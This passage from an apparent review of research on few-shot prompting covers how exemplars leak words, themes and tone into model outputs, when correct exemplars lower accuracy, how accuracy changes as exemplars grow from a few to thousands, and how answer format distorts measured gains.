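To find the attention heads responsible for entrainment, Niu and colleagues trained a mask that switches heads in Llama 3.1 8B on or off. Training rewarded a wide gap between the logits of the correct token and the distracting one, and penalised selecting many heads. Across 15 kinds of fact, the mask selected between 30 and 110 of the model's 1,024 heads. The selected heads differed between kinds of fact, so the model does not seem to have one fixed group of heads for entrainment.

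For questions about capital cities, the mask selected 36 heads. The table shows the average rank of the distracting token among all possible next tokens.

| Prompt and model | Rank of the distracting token |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 1,757 |
| Question after a distracting context | 38 |
| The same, with the 36 heads switched off | 1,290 |

Switching off the heads removed most of the effect. The context made the wrong capital a much stronger candidate, but the correct capital remained the top candidate, with an average rank of 1.00 in all three conditions.

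The model could still use exemplars without these heads. With five exemplars, the correct token was among its top three choices in 97.2% of translation questions, compared with 98.6% before the heads were removed. This suggests that a model can lose some of its tendency to repeat words and still learn from a prompt, whereas in Cho and colleagues' account of label copying, copying and proper use depend on the same mechanism. But the 36 heads had been selected for capital cities, and Niu and colleagues did not test whether removing heads would stop leakage from exemplars.

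None of the distracting contexts in the entrainment experiments was a full exemplar, with a text and a label, and no model had more than 13 billion parameters. Entrainment cannot easily explain a wrong choice between fixed labels, because if "health" and "trade" appear equally often in the prompt, both should become more likely. It may better explain stray words in a label or explanation that the model writes itself.

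### Theme and tone in free text

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) directly tests whether the theme of exemplars carries over into free text. Base models were given three metaphors and had to complete a fourth on a new subject. The original exemplars included life as a journey and love as a battlefield. When the researchers replaced them with metaphors from nature, such as life as a tide and love as a storm, the models' metaphors shifted towards nature. Whether this counts as leakage is debatable, since a user who lists three metaphors from nature may well want another.

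Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, tried to avoid this ambiguity by adding a detail that should not matter. Given "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "eucalyptus leaves". They call this semantic leakage. For each of 109 such prompts, they compared the output with the output for a control prompt that left out the detail, and measured which of the two was closer in meaning to the detail (here, koalas):

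leak rate = (cases where the test output is closer + half of the ties) / all cases

A model that does not leak should have a leak rate of about 50%. The 13 models, three from OpenAI and ten from the Llama family, had leak rates between 61% and 86%, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. If a share s of the outputs leaks and half of the rest are counted as leaks by chance, the leak rate is s + (1 − s)/2, so a rate of 75% means that about half the outputs leak.

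Instruction-tuned models leaked more than their base versions in all five Llama pairs, on all three similarity measures. On one measure, the rate rose from 69.6% to 78.1% for Llama 3 8B, but only from 70.4% to 71.5% for Llama 2 13B, a difference that could be due to chance. Gonen and colleagues suspect that tuning rewards specific, informative replies, but they did not test this. Two human raters who did not know the study's purpose also found leakage in the tuned Llama 3 70B, at an average rate of 66.7%.

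The same thing happened in longer outputs. GPT-4o set a story about a child named Coral by the sea, and when a user mentioned a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes. Some of these replies are less strange than the paper implies, because adjacent sentences are usually related and a model may reasonably treat the koalas as a clue. Exemplars are separate cases, which a model might keep apart more easily, so these rates don't measure how often an exemplar's topic or wording appears in the output.

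A prompt's tone can also leak into the output. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) put an emotional but unrelated sentence before the start of another, as in "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is". They tested 12 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned. They used a separate sentiment classifier to measure whether the added sentence had moved the output towards that sentence's tone, an effect they call expression leakage. Leakage rates ranged from 65% to 77% on prompts written by people and from 61% to 82% on prompts built automatically from web text, again with 50% as the baseline. Negative sentences generally had a stronger effect than positive ones.

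Instruction tuning did not consistently increase leakage in this study. On the automatic prompts, tuning raised expression leakage in five of six pairs of models. On the handwritten ones, it raised the rate in two pairs, lowered it in three and made no difference in one. Telling the tuned models to ignore irrelevant information lowered the rate in four of 12 comparisons and raised it in six, although the paper's introduction describes prompting as a remedy.

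*Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) reports similar evidence from newer models. Seven models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote stories after receiving a secret word that they were told not to reveal. The word never appeared in a story, but its theme often did. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In a second reading, the same model had to match a secret word to one of two stories. Five of the models were right 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A test that only searches the output for an exemplar's words would miss this kind of leakage.

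The secret words did not leak into short jokes. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, so the secret did not influence those jokes. A classification label is even shorter and usually comes from a fixed list, so an exemplar's theme seems more likely to appear in an explanation than in the label.

The two studies reached conflicting results about how model size affects leakage. Holtzman and West found no detectable leakage in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but their guesser identified the right story 84% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter model. Köprü and colleagues found that expression leakage mostly fell as models grew, but they tested none larger than 8 billion parameters. The tasks also differed. In one, the model writes a whole story, and in the other it finishes a sentence.

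### When the label is itself a topic

Naming a text's topic is a hard case because each exemplar's label is itself a topic. A label can show the model how to phrase an answer but still be the wrong answer for the new text.

*TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4 goes through a sample of documents and builds a list of topics. For each document, it either picks a topic from the list or adds a new one. The list starts with two topics written by people, each with a name and a one-sentence description. One such topic is "Trade", which covers the exchange of capital, goods and services. These starting topics are meant to show the format and how broad a topic should be, and need not suit the collection. They are not full exemplars, because they come without texts.

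But "Trade" is also an answer GPT-4 can give. If it files a medical document under "Trade", it may have misread the document or chosen the topic because it appeared in the prompt. To find out which, an experimenter would have to run the same documents without "Trade" on the starting list. Pham and colleagues do not report such a test, but they did vary the prompt for a collection of bills from the US Congress.

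| Change to the TopicGPT set-up | Purity | Number of topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 79 |
| Prompts written for Wikipedia articles | 0.55 | 147 |
| Five example topics instead of two | 0.50 | 123 |
| Documents in a different order | 0.55 | 118 |

Purity here measures how well the model's groups of documents match groups made by people, with 1 as a perfect match. Prompts with examples from the wrong domain barely lowered it. They almost doubled the number of topics, but shuffling the documents also added 39 topics, so the examples may not have caused the whole increase. Purity cannot rule out leakage because it ignores the groups' names. If the model put all the health bills, and no others, under "Trade", its purity score would not drop.

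Weaker models, by contrast, did not even match the example topics' level of detail. GPT-3.5 produced 151 topics and Mistral 7B produced 1,418, most of them too specific to be useful.

Mu, Bai and colleagues (2024) found much the same with open-weight models in *Addressing Topic Granularity and Hallucination in Large Language Models for Topic Modelling*. They included seed topics (sample names without texts) in some prompts to make the answers more uniform, but the models still gave near-duplicate names such as "Music", "Song" and "Music Production". On 1,000 documents from online newsgroups, seed topics reduced the number of different names Llama 2 7B gave from 2,703 to 1,930, but raised the number for Mistral 7B from 2,268 to 2,646.

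In a further test, the models received 100 articles about sport and an instruction to name only topics related to COVID-19. The correct reply was that there were none. Some prompts also contained seed topics such as "side effects". The table gives the percentage of articles that received each kind of answer.

| Model | Seed topics | Correct reply | Topic unrelated to the article | Topic from the article |
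|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | no | 0 | 49 | 51 |
| Llama 2 7B | yes | 0 | 14 | 86 |
| Llama 2 13B | no | 18 | 68 | 14 |
| Llama 2 13B | yes | 32 | 29 | 39 |
| Mistral 7B | no | 29 | 13 | 58 |
| Mistral 7B | yes | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Without seed topics, Llama 2 13B gave 68 of the 100 articles an unrelated topic, such as COVID-19. This error resembles labeling a medical text "trade", but the topic came from an instruction that asked for it, not from an exemplar. The model may have answered "COVID-19" because it followed that instruction too closely.

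When the instruction asked for COVID-19 topics, seed topics made unrelated answers less common in all three open models, the opposite of what one would expect if models simply echoed every topic in the prompt. When the instruction asked for vehicles instead, at most 11% of answers were unrelated, much fewer than before, because the open models mostly ignored the instruction and named topics from the articles. With this instruction, seed topics raised Mistral's rate of unrelated answers from 2% to 9%.

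### The cost of suppressing words from the prompt

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reuse the prompt's words. Bommarito (2026) tried this in *SHELF* while creating a test collection for library classification. Twenty-five models wrote the collection's 62,899 documents, each on an assigned subject, genre and set of topics. The prompts paraphrased the subject and genre but gave the topics by their exact names.

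In the later of two batches, 45.0% of the documents contained topic names in their first 200 words, and only 1.4% contained genre names there. Bommarito attributes the difference to the exact names in the prompt. Some of the difference may be natural, because a text about birds is more likely to contain "birds" than a poem is to contain "poem". Each document was supposed to be about its topics, so the repetition is not topic leakage. But the experiment does show the effect of an instruction that suppresses such words.

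When the prompt told the models to develop the subject without using the topic names as labels, the repetition rate fell from 82.2% to 4.4% in one model and from 61.5% to 23.1% in another. A judge that did not know which prompt had produced each document then checked whether the documents still covered their topics. Coverage had fallen by 11.7 points (uncertainty range 3.4 to 19.5). Adding a reliable definition of each topic reduced the loss to 6.5 points, which could have been chance. Bommarito kept the original prompt.

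Stronger instructions can also push the output too far from a subject. When Holtzman and West told models to avoid every theme connected with the secret word, most wrote stories conspicuously far from its meaning. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds down a highway. Similarly, a model told to avoid the exemplars' subject when classifying may avoid it even when it fits. If the exemplars are about trade, for example, the model may not choose "trade" for a text about import rules for vaccines, though that may be the right label.

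## Correct exemplars that mislead, and too many exemplars

Exemplars can mislead through what they leave out, as well as through what they contain, such as labels the model copies or topics that leak into its answer. If all the texts are of one unusual kind, a model may learn a rule that is wrong for other texts, even though every label is right. Adding more exemplars can also lower accuracy, although in some studies thousands of them still help.

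### When a correct exemplar has negative utility

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, separate an exemplar's correctness from its utility. An exemplar is correct if its label fits its text. Its utility also depends on the rest of the prompt and on the queries:

utility of exemplar i = R(all exemplars except i) − R(all exemplars)

where R, the risk, is the expected share of wrong answers on a given kind of query. Suppose a model mislabels 8% of reviews with 31 exemplars and 10% with a 32nd. The utility of the last exemplar is 8 − 10 = −2 points, so it does harm. On another kind of query, the same exemplar might help.

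The team made correct exemplars that might mislead a model by reversing the sentiment of film reviews from SST-2 and changing the labels to match. For example, they replaced "can" with "can't" in the positive review "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" and labelled the result negative. As a control, they used neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" in place of reviews. Each prompt had 32 exemplars and repeated the instruction to output only "positive" or "negative". The software allowed no other answer, so unreadable replies cannot explain any loss of accuracy. The table shows percent accuracy on ordinary reviews, averaged over 100 random runs.

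| Model | Zero-shot | Ordinary exemplars | Edited exemplars | Neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
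| Qwen3.5 2B | 99.1 | 100.0 | 92.1 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B do far worse with edited exemplars than with none. (The paper's main text gives 96.4% and 98.2% as their scores with ordinary exemplars, but its full results list these as the zero-shot scores.) The scores of the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models hardly change. Smaller models generally lose more, though Llama 2 13B loses less than the 70B model, and the two smaller Qwen3.5 models lose about the same.

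Neutral facts did little harm to most models, so unhelpful text alone can't explain the harm done by the edited reviews. Llama 2 7B is a partial exception. It lost 14 points when neutral facts replaced all the reviews, but less than one point when they replaced three quarters.

### The rule that a negated exemplar suggests

The paper with the edited exemplar about the wonderful film also includes the query "I can say this is a beautiful place". A model could infer any of three rules from the exemplar and its label.

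| Rule | Fits the original exemplar | Fits the edited exemplar | Answer to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the meaning of the whole sentence | yes | yes | positive |
| Words of praise call for "negative" | no | yes | negative |
| Sentences of this form are "negative" | no | yes | negative |

The edited exemplar is consistent with all three rules, but the original contradicts the two false ones. A few ordinary exemplars should therefore keep a model from adopting a false rule, and the results fit this. Llama 2 7B still scored 95.0% with half of its exemplars edited and 80.3% with three quarters edited. Most of the drop in its score came when few or no ordinary reviews remained.

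Llama 2 7B correctly classified 93.6% of the edited reviews when they were queries and the prompt had no exemplars, so it can process negation. It is therefore unlikely that the edited exemplars mislead the model because it ignores the word "can't" and treats them as mislabelled praise.

Label copying is a more plausible cause. The edited reviews share most of their words with the originals, so an attention head that matches the query to similar exemplars could pick out one with negated praise and copy its label. In a further test, Qiu and colleagues made the edited reviews less similar in form to the originals, and small numbers of them did less harm. They did not test for copying directly, and they report only accuracy. A score of 56.9% could come from a model that follows a false rule on some reviews or from one that gives nearly every review the same label.

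The effect of an edited exemplar should also depend on how much influence it has on the answer. Let w be the exemplar's share of the total influence, and m the combined share of all the edited exemplars. Removing this one changes m to

(m − w) / (1 − w)

If half of 32 equally influential exemplars are edited, removing one edited exemplar lowers m from 50% to 48.4%. If that exemplar had 10% of the total influence, removing it would instead lower m to 44.4%. When errors on ordinary reviews rise with m, every edited exemplar has negative utility, and the most influential ones do the most harm.

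An exemplar's position could increase its influence. With 28 of the 32 exemplars edited, Llama 2 7B scored 70.1% when the edited exemplars came first and 58.1% when they came last, next to the query, which fits the known bias towards recent labels. Qiu and colleagues conclude that smaller models are especially sensitive to recent exemplars. But Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 85.2% with the edited exemplars first and 92.8% with them last. Qwen2.5 3B also did worse when they came first.

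### Distraction, or inference from a poor sample

A person who saw 32 negated reviews might reasonably expect more of them. If exemplars affect models in the same way, edited exemplars should improve accuracy on edited queries. Qiu and colleagues tested this with the same prompts. The table shows percent accuracy on edited reviews.

| Model | Zero-shot | Ordinary exemplars | Edited exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
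| Llama 2 7B | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 52.7 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |

Ordinary exemplars now mislead the first three models. They cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy by almost half, and edited exemplars recover most of the loss. These models evidently adapt to the kind of text in the prompt, so "distraction" is a poor name for this effect.

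Their inference is still bad. The labels have plain meanings, the instruction naming the task appears 33 times (once with each exemplar and once with the query), and nothing in the edited exemplars suggests that ordinary praise is negative. A careful reader would classify both kinds of review correctly after seeing either kind, as Gemma 4 31B does. Both Llama models did better on edited reviews with no exemplars than with 32 matching exemplars. The inference would make more sense if the labels were arbitrary, such as "tier A" and "tier B".

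The two smallest models in the table did not adapt at all. With edited exemplars, Qwen3.5 2B classified 92% of ordinary reviews correctly but only 16% of edited ones. A model would produce this pattern if it relied on words such as "wonderful" and ignored the negation, which mattered in all 32 exemplars.

An earlier study of arithmetic found that exemplars containing a useless fact can help a model solve problems that also contain one. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added a useless fact to each problem, such as how far a neighbour travels to the bus station. This made OpenAI's models solve far fewer problems, but they did better when the exemplar also contained a useless fact and showed a solution that ignored it. Qiu and colleagues added useless numbers to the exemplars but not to the queries. On the more complex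 problems, this lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 50.5% to 28.2% and left the accuracy of the 13B and 70B models about the same.

### Mixed effects on hard logic problems

Unedited exemplars can also help one model and hurt another on the same queries. Qiu and colleagues gave models a set of facts and asked whether a statement was true, false or uncertain. Each prompt had eight exemplars with written reasoning. In the edited versions, they added distracting facts and shuffled the order without changing the answers. The table shows accuracy in percent on the hardest problems.

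| Model | Zero-shot | Ordinary exemplars | Exemplars with distracting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |

Ordinary exemplars raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by almost 17 points and lowered Gemma 4 31B's by 1.4. Gemma's loss is small, about twice the typical variation between its five runs. Gemma had the highest zero-shot score, so it had the least room to improve. Qwen3.5 27B also had a high zero-shot score, 82%, but it gained five points.

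Adding distracting facts to the exemplars reduced their benefit but seldom eliminated it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 14B still scored more than ten points higher with the edited exemplars than with none. A correct exemplar can therefore be worth including even if another correct exemplar would help more.

### Accuracy that peaks and then falls

In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) gave seven instruction-tuned models between 0 and 160 exemplars for sorting software requirements into functional and non-functional, or into a dozen finer classes. They compared several ways of choosing exemplars, but mostly used TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives extra weight to rare words, to find the exemplars most similar to each query.

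| Model | Two classes, larger dataset | Twelve classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | best at about 5 to 20 exemplars, then a gradual decline | no significant drop |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B | best at about 5 to 20 exemplars, then a gradual decline | steep decline |
| Llama 3.2 3B | decline from the start | steep decline, worst beyond 80 exemplars |
| DeepSeek-V3 | levels off | marked gain between 120 and 160 exemplars |
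| Mistral 7B | keeps improving | steady overall, but rises and then falls on macro-F1 |

Four of the seven models show over-prompting on the two-class task, but the GPT models do not show it clearly on the twelve-class task. On that task, Mistral's overall score stays steady while its macro-F1 falls. The overall score is an average weighted by class size, so the fall in macro-F1 means Mistral got worse at the rarer classes.

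Llama 3.2 3B also did badly with exemplars in Binkhonain and Alfayaz's tests. On the two-class task, prompts with more than 20 exemplars led it to answer "functional" every time or to guess. Even at its best setting, it recognised 98% of the functional requirements but only 24% of the others. On the twelve-class task, it often gave several labels to one requirement.

Accuracy can also fall after far fewer exemplars. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* tested five models on 200 news items with four topic labels. The table gives macro-F1 for each number of exemplars.

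| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Two of the Llama models do best with no exemplars, and the third loses nearly all its gain when the number of exemplars rises from five to eight. The small test set can't explain drops this large. But the choice of exemplars changed along with their number, and they were ordered by class, so the last few in a longer prompt could share a label. Problems reading the models' answers also make some of the results harder to interpret.

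### Untested explanations for the decline

Tang and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the models' limited ability to use long prompts. They suggest that Mistral 7B avoids it because of sliding-window attention, in which each layer attends only to a fixed stretch of preceding text and receives information from further back through earlier layers. They credit DeepSeek-V3's result to its training on longer texts and to YaRN, a method for extending a model's context window. They also propose that a model may need about 8 billion parameters to use exemplars well.

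They did not test any of these explanations. Testing them would require models that differ only in the feature in question, but these seven also differ in size, training data and developer. Mistral 7B is one of the most stable models even though it is below the proposed size threshold.

The prompts were not very long. The larger dataset has about 15 words per requirement, so 160 exemplars come to about 2,400 words plus labels, and every model tested can take at least 16,000 tokens. A sliding window only matters when a prompt is longer than the window, and many of these prompts may have been shorter.

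Another possible explanation is how Tang and colleagues chose exemplars. TF-IDF selects the closest matches first, so a longer prompt must add weaker ones. Average relevance therefore falls as the number of exemplars rises, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, found that adding exemplars could help or hurt the same model on the same task, depending on how the exemplars were chosen. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 5,390 exemplars from Banking77, a collection of bank customers' questions with 77 labels. When they chose the exemplars most similar to the query within each class, accuracy fell from 83.4% with 77 exemplars to 67.4% with 5,390. When they chose exemplars at random from the whole dataset, accuracy rose until there were about 50 to 70 per label, and reached 82.3% with 5,390.

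This result also casts doubt on an explanation in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, which attributes Llama 3.1 8B's collapse at eight exemplars to a prompt too long for the model. In Upasani and colleagues' test, the same model handled a prompt of about 128,000 tokens.

### When thousands of exemplars help

The strongest evidence that adding exemplars does not generally lower accuracy comes from tasks with many labels. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested models with about 7 billion parameters on five datasets with 6 to 151 labels. For a version of Llama 2 adapted to long prompts, going from 10 to 1,000 exemplars raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points. On many datasets, accuracy kept rising to about 2,000 exemplars.

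The team compared each model's best score with its score at the largest number of exemplars. The largest loss was 2.3 points with randomly chosen exemplars and 5.2 points with exemplars retrieved for their similarity to the query. Both losses occurred on the dataset with only six labels.

A simple calculation shows why the number of labels matters. If all L labels are equally common, the chance that a given label appears at least once among k random exemplars is

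1 − (1 − 1/L)ᵏ

If exemplars are drawn at random from equally common labels, the chance that at least one has the query's label is 99.9% with two labels and ten exemplars. With 151 labels, it is 6% for ten exemplars, 65% for 160 and over 99% for 1,000. Further exemplars therefore soon add little to a two-label prompt, while a 151-label prompt may still lack an example of the query's label. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, is consistent with this. Accuracy on its two-label task rose little beyond 16 to 32 exemplars, while accuracy on the task with more labels was still rising at the largest number tested.

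The order of exemplars matters more in longer prompts if those with the same label are grouped together. In Bertsch and colleagues' tests, grouping 1,169 exemplars by label lowered one model's score by 25.7 points. Random reordering, by contrast, changed less than half as many answers with 1,000 exemplars as with ten. A study that groups exemplars by label could therefore mistake a growing effect of order for an effect of the number of exemplars.

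Bertsch and colleagues also restricted attention between exemplars, so that the model processed each one with only a limited group of others, though the query could still attend to all of them. On Banking77, groups of 50 were enough to keep 95% of the accuracy the model had with full attention. Limiting attention between exemplars therefore need not reduce accuracy much. This does not confirm the explanation for Mistral's improvement, because the experiment did not restrict how far back the query could attend.

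A larger set of possible labels does not guarantee that exemplars will help. *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024) found several tasks on which long prompts did not consistently raise accuracy. Bertsch and colleagues left these tasks out of their analysis, noting that scores on one of them, Discovery, were close to zero at every prompt length.

Some models lose accuracy near the limit of their context window, even where thousands of exemplars help. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) tested 12 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, enough for more than 5,000 exemplars from Banking77. The table shows average scores on four classification tasks and one similar task about geometric shapes.

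| Model | 1,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, 3.8B | 30.3 | 57.3 | 56.8 | 48.7 |
| GLM-4, 9B | 31.6 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 38.8 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2, 72B | 36.4 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Mistral Large, 123B | 49.2 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 61.9 |

All these models do much better with 128,000 tokens of exemplars than with 1,000, but three of them do best somewhere in between. Mistral Large declines the most after its peak, while the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 is still improving at 128,000 tokens, so size does not prevent the decline. Zou and colleagues suspect that Llama 3.1's later training included too few very long texts, but they did not test this.

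On two of the tasks, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B did nearly as well with only the 10% of exemplars most similar to the query as with all of them. Removing that 10% clearly lowered their scores. So a long random list may help mainly because it is more likely than a short one to contain a few exemplars close to the query.

Stronger models seem to stop benefiting from additional exemplars sooner. On the dataset with 151 labels, Bertsch and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B stopped improving early, although they kept giving fewer invalid labels. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports small gains for two OpenAI reasoning models classifying table rows. Going from 8 to 512 exemplars raised accuracy by about 4.7% for GPT-5 mini and 1.8% for o3-mini, and o3-mini did worse with 512 than with 64.

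## How much of the effect is answer format

Examples in the prompt can raise a model's score just by getting it to answer in a form the scoring program can read. According to the format-following explanation, examples help models that would otherwise answer in the wrong form, but may hurt models when imitating an unfamiliar format interferes with classification.

### Two claims that need different tests

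The measurement claim is that exemplars change how many correct answers the scoring program recognises. To test it, an experimenter can keep the replies fixed and read them in two ways. If a gain disappears under the better reading, it came from format. The share of unreadable replies also sets a limit:

gain from readability ≤ share of zero-shot replies that were unreadable

If 3% of the zero-shot replies were unreadable and exemplars raise accuracy by ten points, at least seven points must have another cause.

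The judgement claim is that the form of the examples changes which answer the model reaches. A better parser can't test this, because the change is in the answer itself. Testing it requires showing the model the same examples in several forms and reading the replies with a method that works for every form. If a drop in performance disappears when the examples are written in the model's usual style, their form probably caused the drop.

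### One set of solutions, read twice

The clearest test of the measurement claim uses arithmetic rather than classification. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a dataset of school math word problems. The examples in the prompt were randomly chosen problems from the dataset with written solutions.

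The team extracted the final answer from each solution in two ways. In the first, a fixed rule looked for a number after "####", the marker that comes before the answer in the dataset's own solutions. In the second, the model restated its final answer as a single number. The table shows accuracy in percent with one exemplar. The last two columns split the change from zero-shot into the part that depends on the extraction method and the part that remains when the model restates its answer.

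| Model | Zero-shot | Fixed rule | Restated answer | Due to reading | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 3.0 | 86.9 | −83.9 | −1.7 |
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 60.8 | 72.2 | −11.4 | −11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 10.6 | 78.0 | −67.4 | +10.7 |

Answer format accounts for nearly all of Qwen's apparent collapse. The rule found no valid answer in 96.5% of Qwen's solutions, although most of them were correct. With 16 exemplars, Qwen's score under the rule rose to 81.1%, while its score with restated answers fell from 86.9% to 84.5%. Judged by the rule alone, Qwen would seem to learn quickly from exemplars, although it solved slightly fewer problems with them.

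Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, scored 73.0% under both readings with eight exemplars, almost 11 points below its zero-shot score. Unreadable answers cannot explain the loss, because its answers already followed the dataset's format with eight exemplars.

Llama's gain is also real, but it may have little to do with the content of the exemplars. In one zero-shot reply, Llama gave a wrong answer, reasoned its way to the right one and then went back to the wrong one. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the zero-shot prompt raised its accuracy to 81.4%, slightly higher than with any number of exemplars from the dataset. The exemplars seem to have helped mainly by getting Llama to work through the problem before answering, which is a change in format that also changes the answer itself.

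Pushkin and colleagues also added an instruction describing the answer format. With one exemplar, this cut Qwen's invalid answers under the rule from 96.5% to 0.7%, but its score with restated answers fell from 86.9% to 83.4%. Qwen therefore did somewhat worse when it complied with the format, as the judgement claim predicts, but the other two models did not do worse. The paper's text gives 83.4% as Qwen's best score with exemplars from the dataset, but its results table includes a score of 87.6%, one point below zero-shot.

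### Exemplars in the model's own style

Pushkin and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Exemplars show a model how to work step by step, but they also make it adapt to someone else's style, follow a format and process content irrelevant to the new problem. A model that already works step by step gains little from the guidance but is still distracted.

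To test this, the team replaced the dataset's solutions with each model's own, keeping only those with a correct final answer. In a second version, the model wrote its solutions after the phrase "Let's think step by step". The table shows accuracy in percent for the exemplar prompts with restated answers.

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
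| Eight exemplars from the dataset | 73.0 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| Eight of the model's own | 83.3 | 89.4 | 75.8 |
| Zero-shot with the phrase | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Eight of its own, written after the phrase | 85.5 | 91.5 | 82.0 |

Mathstral's loss shrinks from 10.8 points to 0.5 when the exemplars are its own solutions. Having other problems in the prompt therefore does it little harm, and the cause must be how the dataset's solutions are written. Llama does worse with its own solutions than with the dataset's unless the phrase has first made it work step by step, so a familiar but poor style evidently doesn't help.

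The test does not show which feature of the style matters. A model's own solutions may spell out more steps as well as look different, and a model that imitates terse solutions may skip steps it needs. *LittleLearner* (2026) leaves the same question open. It compares exemplars that have the same arithmetic questions but solutions in different styles. Only solutions in ordinary prose improved on zero-shot, but they were also almost four times as long as the equations-only version.

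Pushkin and colleagues expect that as models improve, the distraction from examples will more often outweigh the guidance. They tested three models, all from 2024, on one dataset, which is not enough to establish such a trend.

The argument applies only partly to classification. Exemplars with bare labels show no working that a model could imitate badly, but more elaborate outputs leave room for bad imitation. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025) reports an example from a task in which models mark faulty arguments in a text. In preliminary tests, the models reproduced the length of the marked passages and the number of fallacies in the exemplars, so they copied part of the answers' content along with the form. The researchers stopped using exemplars because they could not trust the results.

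### Whether recent models use more than the format

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that exemplars do little to help recent models with mathematics beyond aligning the answer format. All their prompts told the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a typeset box. But the standard scoring program for GSM8K took the last number in the reply, which was not always the boxed one. Once the program read the boxed answer instead, zero-shot scores rose above the scores with exemplars.

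That first comparison favours zero-shot prompting because the team corrected only the zero-shot scores. In later tests, the team corrected every score and tried several methods of choosing eight exemplars. Recent models mostly did no better with the exemplars than without them, and sometimes did worse.

Older and weaker models still gained from exemplars. Exemplars clearly helped Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, but not Qwen2.5 1.5B or Llama 3.2 3B. Size cannot explain this, since the two 7B models that gained are larger than both models that did not. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have already learned in training the reasoning patterns that exemplars used to supply.

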